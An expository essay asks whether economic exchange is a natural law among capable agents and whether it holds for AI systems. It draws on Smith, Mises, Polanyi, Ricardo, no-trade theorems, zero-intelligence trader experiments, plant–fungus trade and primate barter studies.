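# Is economic exchange a natural law among capable agents, and does it hold for AI systems?

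## What the claim says and what would make it true

Economic exchange is a transfer in which each side gives something up because the other side does. A farmer who hands over eggs for coins is exchanging, whereas a mother who feeds her child is giving, a burglar is taking, and a soldier who digs a trench on a sergeant's order is obeying. Some gifts can be hard to distinguish from exchange, such as those that custom obliges the receiver to match later or face disgrace. A market is a setting in which many agents exchange and the terms, usually prices, depend on competing offers. Two neighbours can swap a ladder for a saw without a market. An agent, here, is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, whether a person, a firm, an animal or a machine.

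Writers disagree about where exchange comes from. On the natural-law view, sufficiently capable agents will exchange things with one another whatever their origin, culture or design. "Law" here means a regularity that nobody enacted, as in physics, and not the older moral doctrine of natural law. On the institutional view, exchange and markets depend on particular rules, habits and powers that capability alone does not provide. An institution is a set of rules or settled habits that the members of a group expect one another to follow, such as money or a court. Property, broadly, means control over a thing when others respect that control, whether because of law, convention or fear.

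The disagreement matters in practice now that companies build AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to pursue a goal. If the natural-law view is right, these agents will come to trade with one another and with people even if nobody designs them to, whereas on the institutional view they will trade only where someone supplies the rules.

### From reason to trade

Adam Smith gave the natural-law view its first form in the second chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776; Econlib edition), which traces all specialised work to a human propensity to "truck, barter, and exchange one thing for another". He does not settle whether this propensity is an original principle of human nature that cannot be explained further, but he thinks it more probably follows from reason and speech. If it does, anything that reasons and speaks should barter too, whereas a merely human instinct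 for barter would give no reason to expect it in other minds.

Smith's evidence is a contrast between people and dogs. He thinks two greyhounds chasing down a hare only seem to cooperate, because they happen to want the same thing at the same time. Nobody, he writes, ever saw one animal signify to another by gestures and cries "this is mine, that yours; I am willing to give this for that". An animal that wants something from another can only try to win its favour, as a spaniel does when its master is at dinner. People fawn too, but a person in a large society needs help from a great many others and barely has time in a whole life to befriend a few, so it is quicker to offer them something in return.

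Smith also remarks that nobody ever saw a dog trade one bone for another, but the editor of Econlib's text comments that it is unclear what the purpose of such a trade could be. Two dogs with equivalent bones have nothing to gain from a swap, so their failure to swap is no evidence about what dogs are capable of. Smith gives a better example later in the chapter, where he observes that the mastiff's strength gets no support from the greyhound's speed or the sheepdog's docility. These dogs do have different abilities, but they make no use of the differences.

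In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, extended the idea to aliens. He argued that people could converse with them because both would think in similar ways. His argument from economics is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so every intelligence will develop symbols for objects, causes and goals and some method of rationing what it has. His argument from sparseness is that some ideas are much simpler than any others that do the same job, so any search through possible ideas will find them first. He supported this with a small experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most fell into loops. The few that did anything interesting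 all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that no similar idea is nearly as simple as arithmetic, and he suspected that the same is true of other basic ideas, including economic ones.

This argument offers less support for a claim about trade than it first appears to. By "economics" Minsky mostly means allocating scarce resources inside a single mind, which an alien could do very well without ever dealing with anyone else. He mentions trade only near the end, where he supposes that the two species could use shared ideas such as utility to discuss "arrangements for trade and commerce". The experiment concerns only counting. He calls his own arguments "very weak", assumes from the start that the aliens are "motivated to cooperate", and allows that the reasoning may cover only fairly early minds, those still occupied with survival and control of the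 physical world. It is still plausible that a capable agent will probably be able to understand an offer, but the argument doesn't show that it will make one.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that people cooperate because they understand the gains from doing so, not because of an inborn urge to associate. *Human Action* (1949, Mises Institute edition) takes David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, on which two parties can both gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything, and broadens it into a "law of association". If divided labour produces more than isolated labour, and if people are able to realise this, then human action "itself tends toward cooperation and association". In the book's chapter on human society, Mises writes of the rewards of cooperation that "no reasonable being can fail to see this obvious fact".

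This argument has two gaps. First, labour can be divided without exchange, as it is in an ant colony or on a slave plantation. Mises excludes the ants because their cooperation has no conscious aim, but that doesn't exclude the plantation. Second, his law already depends on a state. He grants a few pages later that some people are too narrow-minded or weak-willed to keep to the terms of social life, and that society cannot exist unless the majority is ready to stop them by force.

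### The institutional view

The social scientist Karl Polanyi made the best-known case against this view. Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, calls Smith's propensity "almost entirely apocryphal" and names Mises among the later writers who repeated the mistake. He accepts that markets are old and have been fairly common since the later Stone Age, but argues that they were incidental for most of that time. People lived by obligations to kin and partners, which he calls reciprocity, or by handing goods to a chief or central store that shared them out again, which he calls redistribution. He reserves the term "market economy" for a system directed by market prices alone, and he knows of none before modern times. On this reading, Smith attributed to human nature behaviour that became typical only in the century after him. Hodgson (2016), in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*, criticises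 Polanyi but notes that his following has grown since the crash of 2008. Other scholars dispute how marginal the early markets were.

### Three meanings of "law"

Smith, Mises and Polanyi partly talk past one another, because the statement that exchange is a natural law can mean three different things.

The claim can mean that gains from trade exist, which is to say that two agents can have more by exchanging than they have apart. If a woman with coconuts would rather have fish, and a man with fish would rather have coconuts, a swap would leave both better off, whether or not either of them ever thinks of it. This is a mathematical truth, so no fieldwork could refute it, and Polanyi doesn't need to deny it. Mises similarly calls the theorem of comparative cost "an analytic judgment", one whose conclusion is already contained in its premises.

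The claim can also be a prediction that agents will find these gains and take them. Economists often state this prediction as the Coase theorem. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer words it as the claim that people never pass up a chance to cooperate through mutually advantageous exchange. Holcombe's *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government* includes a condition that Hirshleifer's short version omits, which is that there are no transaction costs. These are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and checking that they are kept. The condition is a large one because real agents always face some transaction costs. Some versions of the theorem also assume that the parties are ready to strike such bargains, so those versions cannot prove that they are.

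The claim can also mean that agents will build markets. James Buchanan, an economist who wanted his whole discipline to start from exchange, saw markets as "the primary institution" for bringing exchanges about, according to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*. On that account a market is a means to exchange, and it takes much more than two willing parties: many traders, some way to compare offers, and usually money. Polanyi's evidence is strongest against this reading, since people may still barter widely in a society whose economy does not run on prices. But Polanyi also says that in some communities the propensity to barter does not appear at all. That challenges the prediction about behaviour, on which the natural-law view depends.

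### A maximiser is not yet a trader

The prediction does not follow from rationality alone. A consistent maximiser ranks outcomes without contradicting itself and always picks the best one open to it, but this does not guarantee that a group of such agents will realise every possible gain from exchange.

An agent can choose well without exchanging anything, as Robinson Crusoe shows. Buchanan used Crusoe in a 1962 address. *What should economists do now?* recounts that the address attacked the idea that economics is the science of constrained maximisation, meaning the choice of the best option within given limits. Alone on his island, Crusoe can choose perfectly between an hour of fishing and an hour of gathering coconuts, but he has nobody to trade with. *On Exchange and Its Gains* quotes Buchanan as calling exchange a "wholly new sort of behaviour", which begins when Friday arrives. Mises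 applies the word to solitary choices as well. In a passage that *The Mises Reader Unabridged* reprints, a lone hunter "exchanges" leisure and a cartridge for food. Mises calls this autistic exchange, as distinct from interpersonal exchange, in which people give in order to receive. If the solitary kind counted, every agent that acts would be engaging in exchange, and the natural-law view would be trivially true.

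Friday's arrival makes trade possible, but also robbery and servitude, and in Defoe's novel he becomes Crusoe's servant. Suppose Crusoe values what he now has at 10, what he would have after a fair swap at 14, and the two men's goods together at 20. He should compare 14 with 20 minus his expected loss from a fight, which includes the risk of defeat. He trades if that loss is more than 6 and robs Friday if it is less, and his choice is equally consistent in either case.

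Hirshleifer built a branch of economics on this comparison. He writes that people can make a living in two main ways, by producing and exchanging things or by appropriating what others have produced. Both respond to scarcity and leave room for rational choice, but production and exchange increase the total available, while conflict only redistributes it, minus whatever the fighting destroys. He proposes a "Machiavelli's Theorem" for conflict as a counterpart to Coase's theorem. Francis Edgeworth had already distinguished exchange from conflict in 1881, in words that *Contract or War?* takes up. He wrote that agents may pursue their own interests with or without the consent of those they affect, and that in a broad sense the first is contract and the second is war.

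Israel Kirzner, a follower of Mises, thought Buchanan was overstating his case. Econlib's *A Liberty Classics Book Review of What Should Economists Do?* reports that he wrote to Buchanan in March 1964, saying that he, Mises and Friedrich Hayek were already studying exchange within the theory of choice. Kirzner had a point. Choice theory doesn't rule out trade, and a model that includes the other agent, the goods and the losses from fighting can produce it. But the result then depends on what the modeller included besides maximisation. Buchanan added a motive. *What should economists do?*, a history of his address, argues that Mises was his real target and that Buchanan wanted economics to study exchange only where it springs from a desire to exchange. That desire resembles Smith's propensity, and Smith left open whether it comes with reason or has to come from somewhere else.

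### The conditions, and what would count against the claim

For the behavioural prediction to hold of any two agents, four things have to be in place.

1. The agents differ, in what they hold, want or can do, by enough that a swap leaves each better off after transaction costs. Mises takes the differences as given by birth and geography. Smith thinks that exchange itself produces most of them: the philosopher and the street porter were much alike until the age of six or eight, and grew apart because each could specialise and buy the rest. The disagreement matters for agents that start out identical, as copies of one AI model do, because only on Smith's account would they have much reason to begin.

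2. They can recognise a deal. The speech that Smith's animals never make has several parts: a claim to one thing, an acknowledgement of another's claim, and an offer that is conditional on a return. An agent that makes such an offer also needs some idea of what the other side wants.

3. Neither can get the goods more cheaply by force or by command. Property comes in at this point. Nobody pays for what the holder cannot withhold, and an agent that can simply give orders has no need to pay either.

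4. Something makes bargains hold. Enforcement is whatever makes breaking a bargain cost more than keeping it, and a court, a reputation or the hope of further business may all provide it. A swap from hand to hand barely needs it. A promise to deliver next month does.

If all four conditions hold, a maximiser trades almost by definition, so the two views can't really disagree about that. They disagree about where the conditions come from. A defender of the natural-law view has to hold that capability tends to bring them about, for instance because clever agents notice more deals and find better ways to commit themselves to keeping them. A defender of the institutional view can reply that cleverness also makes agents better at stealing and at subjugating others, and that courts and property arose from particular historical circumstances.

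A case of capable agents who could gain from exchange but do not exchange would count against the natural-law view. The gains have to be real, which rules out the dogs with their identical bones, and there has to be separate evidence that the agents could have understood an offer. A defender of the view cannot explain every failure to trade by supposing a transaction cost that nobody has measured, because the claim would then fit any behaviour. Cases in favour need the same scrutiny. A language model that proposes a fair swap has learned from an enormous body of human writing, much of it by people who buy and sell, so its offer may just as easily be a product of human institutions as of its own capability.

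## Where the gains from exchange come from

Two agents can gain from a swap whenever they differ in how much of one thing each would give up for another. This is the part of the natural-law view that is a theorem, but it proves less than people often assume, and some pairs of agents have nothing to gain from a swap.

### Different tastes and fixed goods

Suppose Anna and Ben each have ten loaves and ten pieces of beef. Anna would give up as many as three loaves for another piece of beef, while Ben would give up a piece for anything more than one loaf. If Anna gives Ben two loaves for one piece, she gives up one loaf less than she was willing to, and Ben gets one loaf more than he needed to agree to the trade. There are still twenty loaves and twenty pieces of beef, but both people are better off. Any trade of between one and three loaves for a piece would also leave them both better off.

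The gains run out as Anna and Ben keep trading. The Victorian economist Jevons explains in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* that a limited quantity of anything is enough to satisfy a want, so the more of it people have, the less urgently they need the next portion. As Anna gets more beef and has less bread, she offers fewer loaves for another piece of beef, and Ben asks for more. They stop when the most she will offer equals the least he will accept, perhaps two loaves. The allocation is then Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can gain from a further rearrangement unless somebody else loses. Even people with the same tastes can gain from trade if their holdings differ, as in Jevons's example of a man with plenty of bread who meets a man with plenty of beef.

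*The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes a real case close to Anna and Ben's. Radford was a prisoner of war in Italy and Germany, where the prisoners received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels and produced almost nothing themselves, but still traded. In the simplest deals, a non-smoker exchanged his cigarettes for a smoker's chocolate ration. Coffee extract sold cheaply among the tea-drinking English but fetched a high price in the French part of the camp.

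### Ricardo's case

Production is another source of gains. In the chapter *On Foreign Trade* of his *Principles* (1817), David Ricardo supposed that a quantity of cloth takes a year's labour from 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, but both countries gain if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine. England gets wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90.

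Suppose that in an hour agent A can make 12 units of X or 12 of Y, and agent B can make 2 of X or 6 of Y. A is faster at both, but the terms of trade depend on opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by using its time one way rather than another. A gives up one Y for each X it makes, since it can make either in five minutes, whereas B gives up three. B therefore has a comparative advantage in Y, meaning that it makes Y at a lower opportunity cost than A does, even though it is only half as fast. Each agent then shifts some time towards the good in which it has the comparative advantage.

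| Change | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A moves one hour from Y to X | +12 | −12 |
| B moves three hours from X to Y | −6 | +18 |
| Both together | +6 | +6 |

The pair now has 6 more of each good, though neither agent has worked longer. At a price of 2 Y per X, B can buy 6 X from A for 12 Y. A then has the 12 Y it gave up making and 6 more X, while B has the 6 X it gave up making and 6 more Y. Any price between 1 and 3 Y per X leaves both better off. Below 1, A would do better to make its own Y, and above 3, B would do better to make its own X.

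### Multiplying one side's output

If A becomes a thousand times as productive, it can make 12,000 X or 12,000 Y in an hour. A still gives up one Y for each X it makes, and B's trade-off has not changed, so both can still gain by trading at a rate between 1 and 3 Y per X. In general, an agent that can make *x* units of X or *y* units of Y in an hour gives up *y*/*x* units of Y for each X, and multiplying both numbers by the same factor doesn't change the ratio.

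This proves that both sides can gain from trade however superior one of them is, provided their opportunity costs differ. John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, points out that if one country is better than another at producing both goods by the same degree, neither has a motive to trade. Uneven progress can therefore end a trade by making the opportunity costs equal. If A had become three times as good at Y and no better at X, it would give up three Y for each X, as B does, and neither would gain from trading.

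The proof also does not show how large the gain is. Suppose B spends three hours making 18 Y and sells them to the improved A at just under 3 Y per X, the best price A can get. A pays slightly more than 6 X, which take it about 1.8 seconds to make, for Y that would have taken it 5.4 seconds. B's three hours of work therefore save A about 3.6 seconds. If dealing with B takes A longer than that, A is better off making the Y itself. The price range still exists however productive A becomes, but A's gain shrinks, and transaction costs that do not shrink with it will eventually exceed it.

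The proof also doesn't show that B can live on what it earns. An hour of B's work yields 6 Y, which buy fewer than 6 X at any price above 1 Y per X, however productive A becomes. If B has to consume 7 X for every hour it works, it will starve even though it gains from trade. This possibility bears on human wages in an economy with very capable AI.

Ricardo left aside how the gain is divided, and Mill worked out how far the theory settles it. The two cost ratios set the limits on the price, and the actual price depends on how much each side wants at each price. In Mill's extreme case, Germany wants a fixed quantity of cloth, however cheap it gets. England wants a great deal of German linen, so it has to keep lowering the price of its cloth until Germany gets nearly all the gain. Mill expected equal shares to be more common than any other single ratio, but unequal shares to be much more common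 overall. The division probably also depends on what the parties know about other offers. Radford recalls that the Sikh prisoners at first traded their tinned beef for practically any other food, but began to insist on jam and margarine as rough scales of value became established.

Finally, the arithmetic compares trading with being left alone, so the price range doesn't protect B if A can take B's 18 Y. Ricardo's result also depended on capital staying in its home country. He conceded that if English capital and labour could move freely, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if the wine and the cloth were both made in Portugal. Similarly, if B's output depends on land or electricity that A could use a thousand times better, the largest gain comes from moving those resources to A. A might buy them, which would still be exchange, but B would then be living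 on the proceeds from selling its property instead of on its work, and only if A respected B's property rights.

### Agents that start out the same

If Anna and Ben had the same tastes as well as the same food, they would gain nothing by swapping, like Smith's dogs with their equivalent bones. The same would be true of two copies of one AI model, unless they came to differ as Smith's philosopher and porter did. In *Specialization and Division of Labor*, Yang and Ng (1998) call Ricardo's kind of comparative advantage exogenous because the differences exist before anyone decides what to do. They call Smith's kind endogenous because specialising creates the differences.

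The time it takes to learn is the simplest reason identical workers can gain from exchange. Suppose two workers have ten hours each, and each of two goods, X and Y, takes two hours to learn and then an hour per unit to make. A worker who learns both has six hours left and can make 3 X and 3 Y. If each worker learns only one good, one makes 8 X and the other makes 8 Y, and after they trade half their output, each has 4 X and 4 Y. Charles Babbage had recognised by 1832 that the division of labour reduces duplicated learning. The saving may be small for software, because what one copy learns can sometimes be transferred easily to another.

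*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) models this idea with workers who are intrinsically identical. Each unit of output requires a range of tasks. A team of *n* workers divides the range equally, so each worker has more time to become good at fewer tasks. Output per worker is then proportional to *n*^θ, where θ is positive and rises with the payoff from time spent acquiring skill. Without coordination costs, everyone in the market would join one team. These costs arise because specialists may shirk, mislead one another or hold out for a bigger share. The best team size is reached when another member would raise coordination costs per worker by as much as output per worker.

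These are gains from specialising, and they become gains from exchange only if the specialists trade. Becker and Murphy's team can be a set of firms that buy from one another or a single firm, and identical copies run as one organisation could get the whole benefit without a sale. Specialists who rely on trade take a risk, because a worker who has learned only X is badly placed if nobody will sell it Y. Smith, in the chapter on Econlib, thinks the certainty of being able to exchange their surplus encourages people to take up one occupation.

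Identical parties can also grow different without all of them clearly benefiting. Moro and Norman, in *Endogenous Comparative Advantage*, model two identical countries where firms cannot observe a worker's skills perfectly, so they judge each worker partly by how much that country's workers have invested in skills overall. Workers have more reason to invest in a country whose workers have a good reputation, so the two countries can develop different skill levels and begin to trade. The effects of trade on welfare in this model are ambiguous.

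### Trade on information alone

People also trade because they disagree about the future. A grain trader who hears privately that the harvest will fail may want to buy grain before the price rises. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that under certain conditions such a trader will never find a willing seller.

They assume that earlier trading produced an allocation that was Pareto-optimal given what everyone believed at the time. They also assume that no trader likes risk for its own sake. The traders may disagree about how likely a bad harvest is, but they agree on how likely any piece of evidence would be if the harvest were bad, and how likely it would be if the harvest were good. When a trade goes through, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone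 knows it, and so on without end.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that private reports arrive, that everyone then accepts some trade, and that at least one trader strictly prefers it to doing nothing. Because their acceptance is common knowledge, there is a set of circumstances in which everyone would accept, and every trader can tell when one of those circumstances has arisen. Before any report arrived, the traders could therefore have signed a contract to make this trade in those circumstances and otherwise do nothing. At least one of them would have expected to gain by signing, and none would have expected to lose. The contract might contain side bets on the reports, but traders who agree about evidence and dislike risk can average these out without loss. The resulting contract would have improved on the original allocation, which contradicts the assumption that the allocation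 was optimal. So the traders accept a trade only if they are all indifferent between it and doing nothing, and if they are all strictly averse to risk, they do not trade.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet. In this version, which adds names and a harvest, Ruth wins if the harvest is good and Sam wins if it is bad. One of five reports is true, and Ruth and Sam each learn only partial information about which one.

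| True report | Chance with good harvest | Chance with bad harvest | Ruth learns | Sam learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose report 3 is true. Ruth knows only that the true report is 3 or 4, so she thinks a good harvest is two-thirds likely. Sam knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks a bad harvest is two-thirds likely. If they think no further, they bet. They still bet if each also considers whether the other would accept, because Ruth expects Sam to accept whether the report is 3 or 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

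The bet loses its appeal if they follow the reasoning to its end. Sam would refuse if he learned that the report was 1. So if Ruth had learned "1 or 2", Sam would accept only if the report was 2. That report is bad for her, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Sam should refuse if he has learned "4 or 5". Ruth has in fact learned "3 or 4", so she can infer that Sam will accept only if the report is 3, which makes the harvest an even chance. Sam reaches the same conclusion about Ruth. If they dislike risk even slightly, both decline. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who would not join any club that would have him as a member.

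More reasoning leads to less trade here, but this doesn't count against the natural-law view, because a dollar won by Ruth is a dollar lost by Sam and they have missed no joint gain. The example does show that trade doesn't prove there are gains from trade, since the less thoughtful Ruth and Sam each expect to profit from a bet on which they cannot both profit. The theorem also doesn't rule out trade for reasons other than differences in information. In Radford's camp, each new issue of rations again left people with goods that others wanted more, so non-smokers still had reason to sell their cigarettes.

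The theorem's weak point is the assumption of common knowledge. Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can move to reflect private information even though nobody trades, but they admit that explaining how would take a model of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they assume what they need to explain, because traders with the expectations they describe can already calculate the equilibrium price. Real traders cannot, so the theorem is better evidence about an ideal market than about any actual one.

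### Limits on computing power

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, ask whether AI agents that share all their beliefs might still trade because their computing power is finite. In their model, two agents play an endlessly repeated game, choosing from a finite set of moves each round. Each agent commits in advance to a repeating pattern of moves, and its payoff is the long-run average. The maximum length of the pattern represents the agent's computing power, and at first each agent must use that full length. Li and Deng then let both lengths grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero, and ask whether the agents can approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

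They prove that such agents can approach an equilibrium in every game of this kind if, from some point on, their pattern lengths always differ. If the lengths stay equal, the agents cannot do so in some games, such as Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one player scores a point if the coins match while the other scores if they differ. Suppose the matching player repeats heads-tails and the other repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, every move in one pattern meets every move in the other exactly once, and each player scores half the time. The matching player could raise its average to two-thirds by always showing tails, a gain of one-sixth, but this possible gain shrinks as the patterns get longer. When the patterns are equally long, the same moves meet in every repetition. A player that scores no more than half the time could then switch to a pattern that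 wins every round, so the possible gain never falls below one-half. When Li and Deng let agents use shorter patterns than they are capable of, some player in Matching Pennies can always gain at least one-third by switching, however capable the agents are.

Li and Deng's mathematics is sound, but it is not about exchange. They count reaching an equilibrium as "no trade" and failing to reach one as trade, since the players would keep wanting to adjust. In Matching Pennies no goods change hands and there is no joint gain. Equilibrium also does not rule out trade. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* shows, as the simplest no-trade result, that risk-averse agents with a common prior do not trade in a Nash equilibrium if their initial allocation is Pareto-optimal. Where the allocation is not optimal, as with A and B before they specialise, trading can itself be the equilibrium. Equal computing power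 would not disturb that equilibrium. If accepting a swap is each side's best reply to the other's acceptance, both can repeat "accept" forever, and a pattern of any length can do that. Equal computing power causes trouble only in games like Matching Pennies, where a player has to be unpredictable.

The model also fits AI agents only loosely. Li and Deng defend the fixed sequences by arguing that a language model's weights do not change while it is in use. But a language model with fixed weights can still respond to what the other side has just done, which their players cannot. Their open questions include games with more than two players and a general result for agents that hold back some of their power. Their warning that slightly unequal AI agents could bring markets to a halt therefore has little support.

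Milgrom and Stokey's bet suggests a more direct link between limited computing and trade. Ruth and Sam bet when they stop reasoning after a step or two, and AI agents that stop equally early could bet with one another for the same reason. Such a bet would move money from one side to the other without increasing their combined wealth.

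## How much intelligence exchange requires

Clever agents do not always exchange more than simple ones, which is evidence against the idea that capability leads agents to exchange. Fungi and programs that bid at random can do something very close to trading, while chimpanzees often refuse to barter even when they would get a food they prefer.

### Programs that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that submitted random bids. The market was a double auction, in which buyers name bids and sellers name asking prices at the same time, and a sale goes through whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer has a value, which is what a unit is worth to it, and each seller has a cost. A sale creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and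 the price determines how the two split it. The market's efficiency is the total gain from all sales as a share of the largest total possible.

The programs did not learn or try to make a profit. Gode and Sunder imposed only a budget rule, under which no buyer could pay more than its value and no seller could accept less than its cost. A buyer with a value of 10 therefore picked a bid at random between 0 and 10. This was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 percent.

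The budget rule guarantees that no sale makes a loss, and the auction usually gives the unit to the buyer who values it more. A buyer with a value of 10 bids above 5 half the time, while a buyer with a value of 5 never does. When the wrong buyer wins, that buyer's value is most likely nearly as high, so the loss is usually small. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) found that this also holds when the programs trade two goods in an economy like Anna and Ben's.

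This probably overstates the role of the market's rules. In an experiment, the experimenter assigns the values and can block a bid that exceeds them. In an ordinary market only the buyer knows what a unit is worth to her, so the budget rule describes a trader sensible enough not to buy at a loss. The result also depends on letting the programs keep drawing new random bids. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops this assumption and finds that the budget rule is no longer enough for efficiency. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, although it lowers it slightly when programs can redraw. The market's rules still matter, since the double auction does better than the other sequential procedures in the comparison.

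More intelligence can also make a market worse. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that smart trading programs did not necessarily improve a double auction, and that efficiency rose when the traders had less freedom.

The random programs do exchange, in the sense that each gives up one thing for another. But the auction makes each payment conditional on delivery, and the programs cannot make a bargain outside it. So traders need almost no intelligence to exchange if somebody else has already built an institution that finds partners, matches offers and enforces sales.

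### Roots, fungi and cleaner fish

Nobody designed the exchanges that biologists study. In *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) define trade as the exchange of goods and services for other goods and services. They argue that something like a market arises wherever organisms can choose their trading partners. One of their main examples is mycorrhiza, a partnership between plant roots and fungi. The fungus supplies phosphorus and other minerals from the soil, and the plant supplies carbon as sugars and fats. *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots* dates the partnership's origin to roughly 450 million years ago.

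Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues found in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (2011) that plants and mycorrhizal fungi both favour good suppliers. Milius, reporting on the study, explains that roots detect which fungal threads are providing plenty of a mineral and send them more carbon, while the fungi send more minerals to roots that supply them well. Alastair Fitter, a biologist who did not take part, told The Scientist that the findings overturn the widely accepted view that the plant is in control. Discover contrasts this partnership with that between legumes and the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. A legume can starve unproductive bacteria of oxygen, and the bacteria cannot retaliate, whereas plants and fungi each have many partners and can turn to others.

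Wyatt and colleagues, whose model Hammerstein and Noë describe, showed how this could produce something like a market price. If each organism divides what it supplies among its partners in proportion to the benefit it gets from each, they all end up trading at the same rate, although no organism knows the rate. In the model, trade survives only if each trader has enough competitors of its own kind. Competition also leads the fungi to stop acquiring carbon themselves, much as Ricardo's countries stop making one of the goods. When Hammerstein and Noë wrote, nobody knew whether real plants and fungi divide their supplies this way.

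These transfers are exchange only if each side gives because the other does. The findings of Kiers and colleagues indicate that each gives for this reason, even though neither organism understands that it is trading. But biologists also discuss a "surplus C" hypothesis, in which plants pass on carbon they have no use for. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* (Duan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers this hypothesis alongside the market theory. If plants would pass on the carbon whatever they got back, it is closer to a by-product than to something given in exchange.

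Cleaner fish are a less clear case. Cleaner wrasses on coral reefs eat dead skin and parasites off other fish, known as clients, but sometimes bite off more than that. The client gives up nothing of value with its parasites, so the cleaner's main sacrifice is the extra mouthful it could have taken. Hammerstein and Noë cite evidence that clients that can travel to another cleaner get better service than clients that cannot. This suggests that cleaners bite less when the client could leave, which is at least close to exchange. Hammerstein and Noë's definition is broader, though. They also count as a "forced trade" a parasite that destroys a fish's tongue and then serves as its replacement, which is taking followed by partial compensation.

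These organisms lack flexibility. An individual root inherits a particular response to phosphorus and cannot start trading its carbon for a new good. Natural selection can thus produce exchange without intelligence, but only over many generations and for particular goods and kinds of partner. An intelligent agent might be able to recognize a new opportunity to trade within its own lifetime.

### Monkeys and apes

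Monkeys can learn to make such a deal. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, taught capuchin monkeys to spend small aluminium discs on food. In each session, a monkey got a budget of discs, usually twelve, and entered a chamber alone. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides, each showing a food in one hand and holding out the other, which was empty. When the monkey put a disc in an experimenter's empty hand, it received that experimenter's food.

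Chen and colleagues then tested whether three of the monkeys responded to prices. Once a monkey's choices had settled, the experimenter who sold apples began giving two pieces per disc instead of one. The researchers also cut the monkey's budget to nine or ten discs, so that it could still afford roughly what it had bought before. One monkey raised the share of its discs that it spent on apples from 47 to 69 percent, and another from 42 to 64 percent. The third kept spending about half its discs on apples, so it may not have noticed the price change.

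In a later experiment, both experimenters always handed over one piece of apple, but one first displayed two pieces and then took one away. In 79 percent of trials, five monkeys chose the experimenter who had displayed only one piece. The experimenters swapped sides after every trial, so the monkeys had to recognise the one they preferred and follow that person across the chamber.

A monkey gives up little when it buys food with a disc, since the disc has no other use. Bartering one food for another is harder, because the animal has to hand over something it could eat. Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzee Autarky*, tested this with ten chimpanzees in Texas that had already learned to exchange tokens. The researchers first offered grapes in return for popcorn, which the chimpanzees did not much like. The chimpanzees held out many objects from their surroundings but rarely the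 popcorn, and they needed further training before all of them exchanged food for food.

In the main test, each chimpanzee received thirty pieces of a food and could swap them one at a time for grapes. Brosnan and colleagues compared the proportion of pieces it swapped with how often it had chosen a grape when offered both foods.

| Food the chimpanzee held | Chose a grape over it | Swapped it for a grape |
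|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 90% | 93% |
| Cucumber | 83% | 52% |
| Apple | 79% | 2% |

The chimpanzees therefore bartered when the gain was large and tended to eat what they had when it was small. They never swapped grapes for apple, so they were not giving food away indiscriminately. Choosing a grape 79 percent of the time shows how often a chimpanzee prefers grapes but not how strongly, and a slight preference may not be worth the trouble of a swap. This could explain why they tended to keep their apple, but it fits the results from Georgia less well. Four other chimpanzees there always chose M&M sweets over sweet potato, yet swapped only 63 percent of their sweet potato for them.

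The four Georgia chimpanzees had taken part in cognitive experiments since infancy, and three had learned to communicate with symbols. They traded in much the same pattern as the Texas group. The sample is small and the foods were different, but this is some evidence that extra cognitive training doesn't make a chimpanzee much more inclined to trade.

Brosnan and colleagues also note that spontaneous exchange of goods between chimpanzees is almost unknown. But Hammerstein and Noë describe high-ranking male chimpanzees that support lower-ranking males in fights in return for grooming. They also describe an experiment in which wild vervet monkeys groomed a low-ranking female more after she became able to provide food for the group, then groomed her less once a second female could do the same. This looks like competition lowering a price, with no human as a trading partner.

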